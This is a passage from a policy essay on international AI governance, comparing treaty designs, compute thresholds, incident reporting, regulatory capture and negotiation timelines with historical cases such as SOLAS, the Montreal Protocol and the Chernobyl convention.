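A framework convention on AI might require governments to have advanced models tested and to report serious incidents. Its annexes would specify the models, tests and deadlines. Parties could amend the annexes by tacit acceptance, as under SOLAS, or by a vote that binds all parties, as for adjustments under the Montreal Protocol. They would need regular meetings and a small secretariat, but no large agency.

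The UN's latest proposal has a similar name but is less ambitious. On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wants countries to develop it within a year. It would cover safety tests, independent checks of advanced models and the reporting of serious incidents across borders. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that Guterres wants compatible national systems rather than one global model, and that there is no evidence of support from Washington or Beijing.

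The framework would help countries build their own capacity, which many of them lack. Gill cites World Development Report figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. He has said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. If governments later wanted a binding convention, they could reuse parts of the framework, as negotiators reused the IAEA's guidelines in 1986.

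States that join a true framework convention agree to be bound by annexes nobody has written yet. They have accepted this for lifeboats and refrigerants, but they may be much less willing to do so for a technology on which they think their military and economic strength depends. The Council of Europe's AI convention reflects such reluctance, since every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. The fast procedure for annexes would also be useless until the framework convention entered into force. Requiring only three ratifications, as the Chernobyl notification convention did, could bring it into force quickly, but the rules would then bind only three countries.

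States might also commit to the wrong details too early. Belfield notes that 10^26 calculations had become a common threshold for closer scrutiny of a model, while the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. Governments chose computing power because they can measure it before training ends, whereas they often don't learn what a model can do until later. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which would not affect a threshold that counts calculations. Better training methods, however, could let a company reach the same ability with fewer calculations and stay below the threshold.

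This is a good reason to keep such numbers out of the main text of a treaty. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol took effect much sooner than amendments that needed ratification. If a treaty required ratification for every change, its rules would risk being out of date for the models in use.

### Drafts and experts without a new body

The easiest preparation is to write the rules in advance and leave open who will adopt them. For a duty to warn, experts could agree on which AI incidents count, what a government must report, how quickly it must report, and who would pass the warning on to other countries. The United States and China need to settle the first three anyway for their own incident channel.

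The drafters would have some existing law to build on. Chesterman points out that even without a treaty, states must take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not harm other states, and must notify countries that may be harmed. He applies these duties to AI systems. But the duty to notify has no agreed threshold or timetable for AI, and a government could claim that an incident was not serious enough to report.

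Experts have already proposed material for such drafts. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems with advanced hacking abilities, set standards for containing them, and keep a registry of serious security incidents. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the scientists want developers to adopt strict containment immediately and to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first. Governments could agree on the containment standard and the form for reporting incidents long before they agree on the body.

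French President Emmanuel Macron has gathered support for another text, the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by the time of the Bridgetown summit. He told the summit that companies should have to accept the call's principles to gain access to markets. If a large market such as the EU adopted that condition, the call would have some force without a treaty, as port rules did in shipping.

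The main weakness of ready-made drafts is that they don't make governments want a rule. The verification protocol for biological weapons failed despite having a complete draft. Even governments that favour regulation may see no need for an international text. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

Somebody would also have to call a meeting after a disaster. A government can do this without a standing organization, as Switzerland did for the Geneva Convention and Canada did for the mine ban. For AI, both Washington and Beijing would have to be willing to accept that government's invitation. The UN General Assembly could open talks instead, but its cybercrime treaty took five years.

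### Capture and deadlock

Any of these arrangements could come to serve the companies it was supposed to control (regulatory capture). In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) complains that the UN has no technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work. British and American institutes test advanced models, but under voluntary agreements, and he asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. He thinks companies would cooperate with a UN body because passing an evaluation gives them a credential.

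That incentive is also a reason for caution, because a body that depends on voluntary access has to keep companies willing to provide it. Companies also have much of the expertise. Even organizations with legal powers are open to pressure. IMO's members relaxed the rules on ferry bulkheads after lorry operators complained, and ICAO's Council postponed distress tracking for aircraft manufacturers. A legal right of access and a budget that does not come from companies would reduce the risk, but governments would have to agree to both.

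The opposite danger is deadlock. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons show how slow consensus can be. Governments extended those talks to 2028 shortly before the Bridgetown summit. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries with advanced AI could deal with urgent risks first, though other countries might then be harder to bring in. Majority voting would help less than it did with landmines. A mine ban protects people in the countries that join even if some powers stay out, but an AI rule that bound neither the United States nor China would miss most of the systems it was written for.

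### Setting the rules against the pace of AI

An existing organization would save time, and time may matter more for AI than it did for ships. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that systems can complete, in hours of skilled human work. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), said this length had been doubling "roughly every four months". Dividing each historical timetable, in months, by four gives the number of doublings that would fit into it if the trend held. The last column starts with a system that can do a one-hour task and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

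| Case | Period | Months | Doublings | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl notification convention | Accident to entry into force | 6 | 1.5 | Almost 3 hours |
| Ferry rules after the Herald | Accident to entry into force | 31 | About 8 | About 215 hours, or over five weeks of work |
| Founding of the IAEA | Eisenhower's proposal to entry into force | 44 | 11 | About 2,050 hours, or a year of work |
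| Aircraft tracking after MH370 | Disappearance to application | 56 | 14 | About 16,400 hours, or eight years of work |

If AI rules followed these timetables, one as slow as the aircraft-tracking rule would arrive when AI systems were very different from the one that caused the disaster. All three rules came from organizations that already existed. If states had to found one first, eleven doublings might pass before it could adopt anything, although China and its partners went from the proposal for WAICO to a signed agreement in only a year.

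We can infer much less about danger from this arithmetic. A system that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as likely to cause a disaster, and nobody knows whether the trend will last for another 14 doublings. The periods also measure different things. After six months the Chernobyl convention bound only three states, whereas the ferry rules bound nearly all the parties to SOLAS. The 56 months for aircraft tracking include about three years' notice that ICAO's Council chose to give airlines, and the Council could give less notice of a more urgent rule.

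The effect of delay depends on the kind of rule. A duty to report serious accidents would be as useful after 14 doublings as on the day states adopted it, but a list of required tests might be out of date after two or three unless someone had the power to revise it.

National governments can also act while an international rule is still in draft. Accascina describes how the US government used export controls in 2026 to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later it allowed about a hundred American institutions to use the model again. The White House made both decisions faster than any international procedure would have allowed, but European officials complained that they now depended on choices made in Washington.
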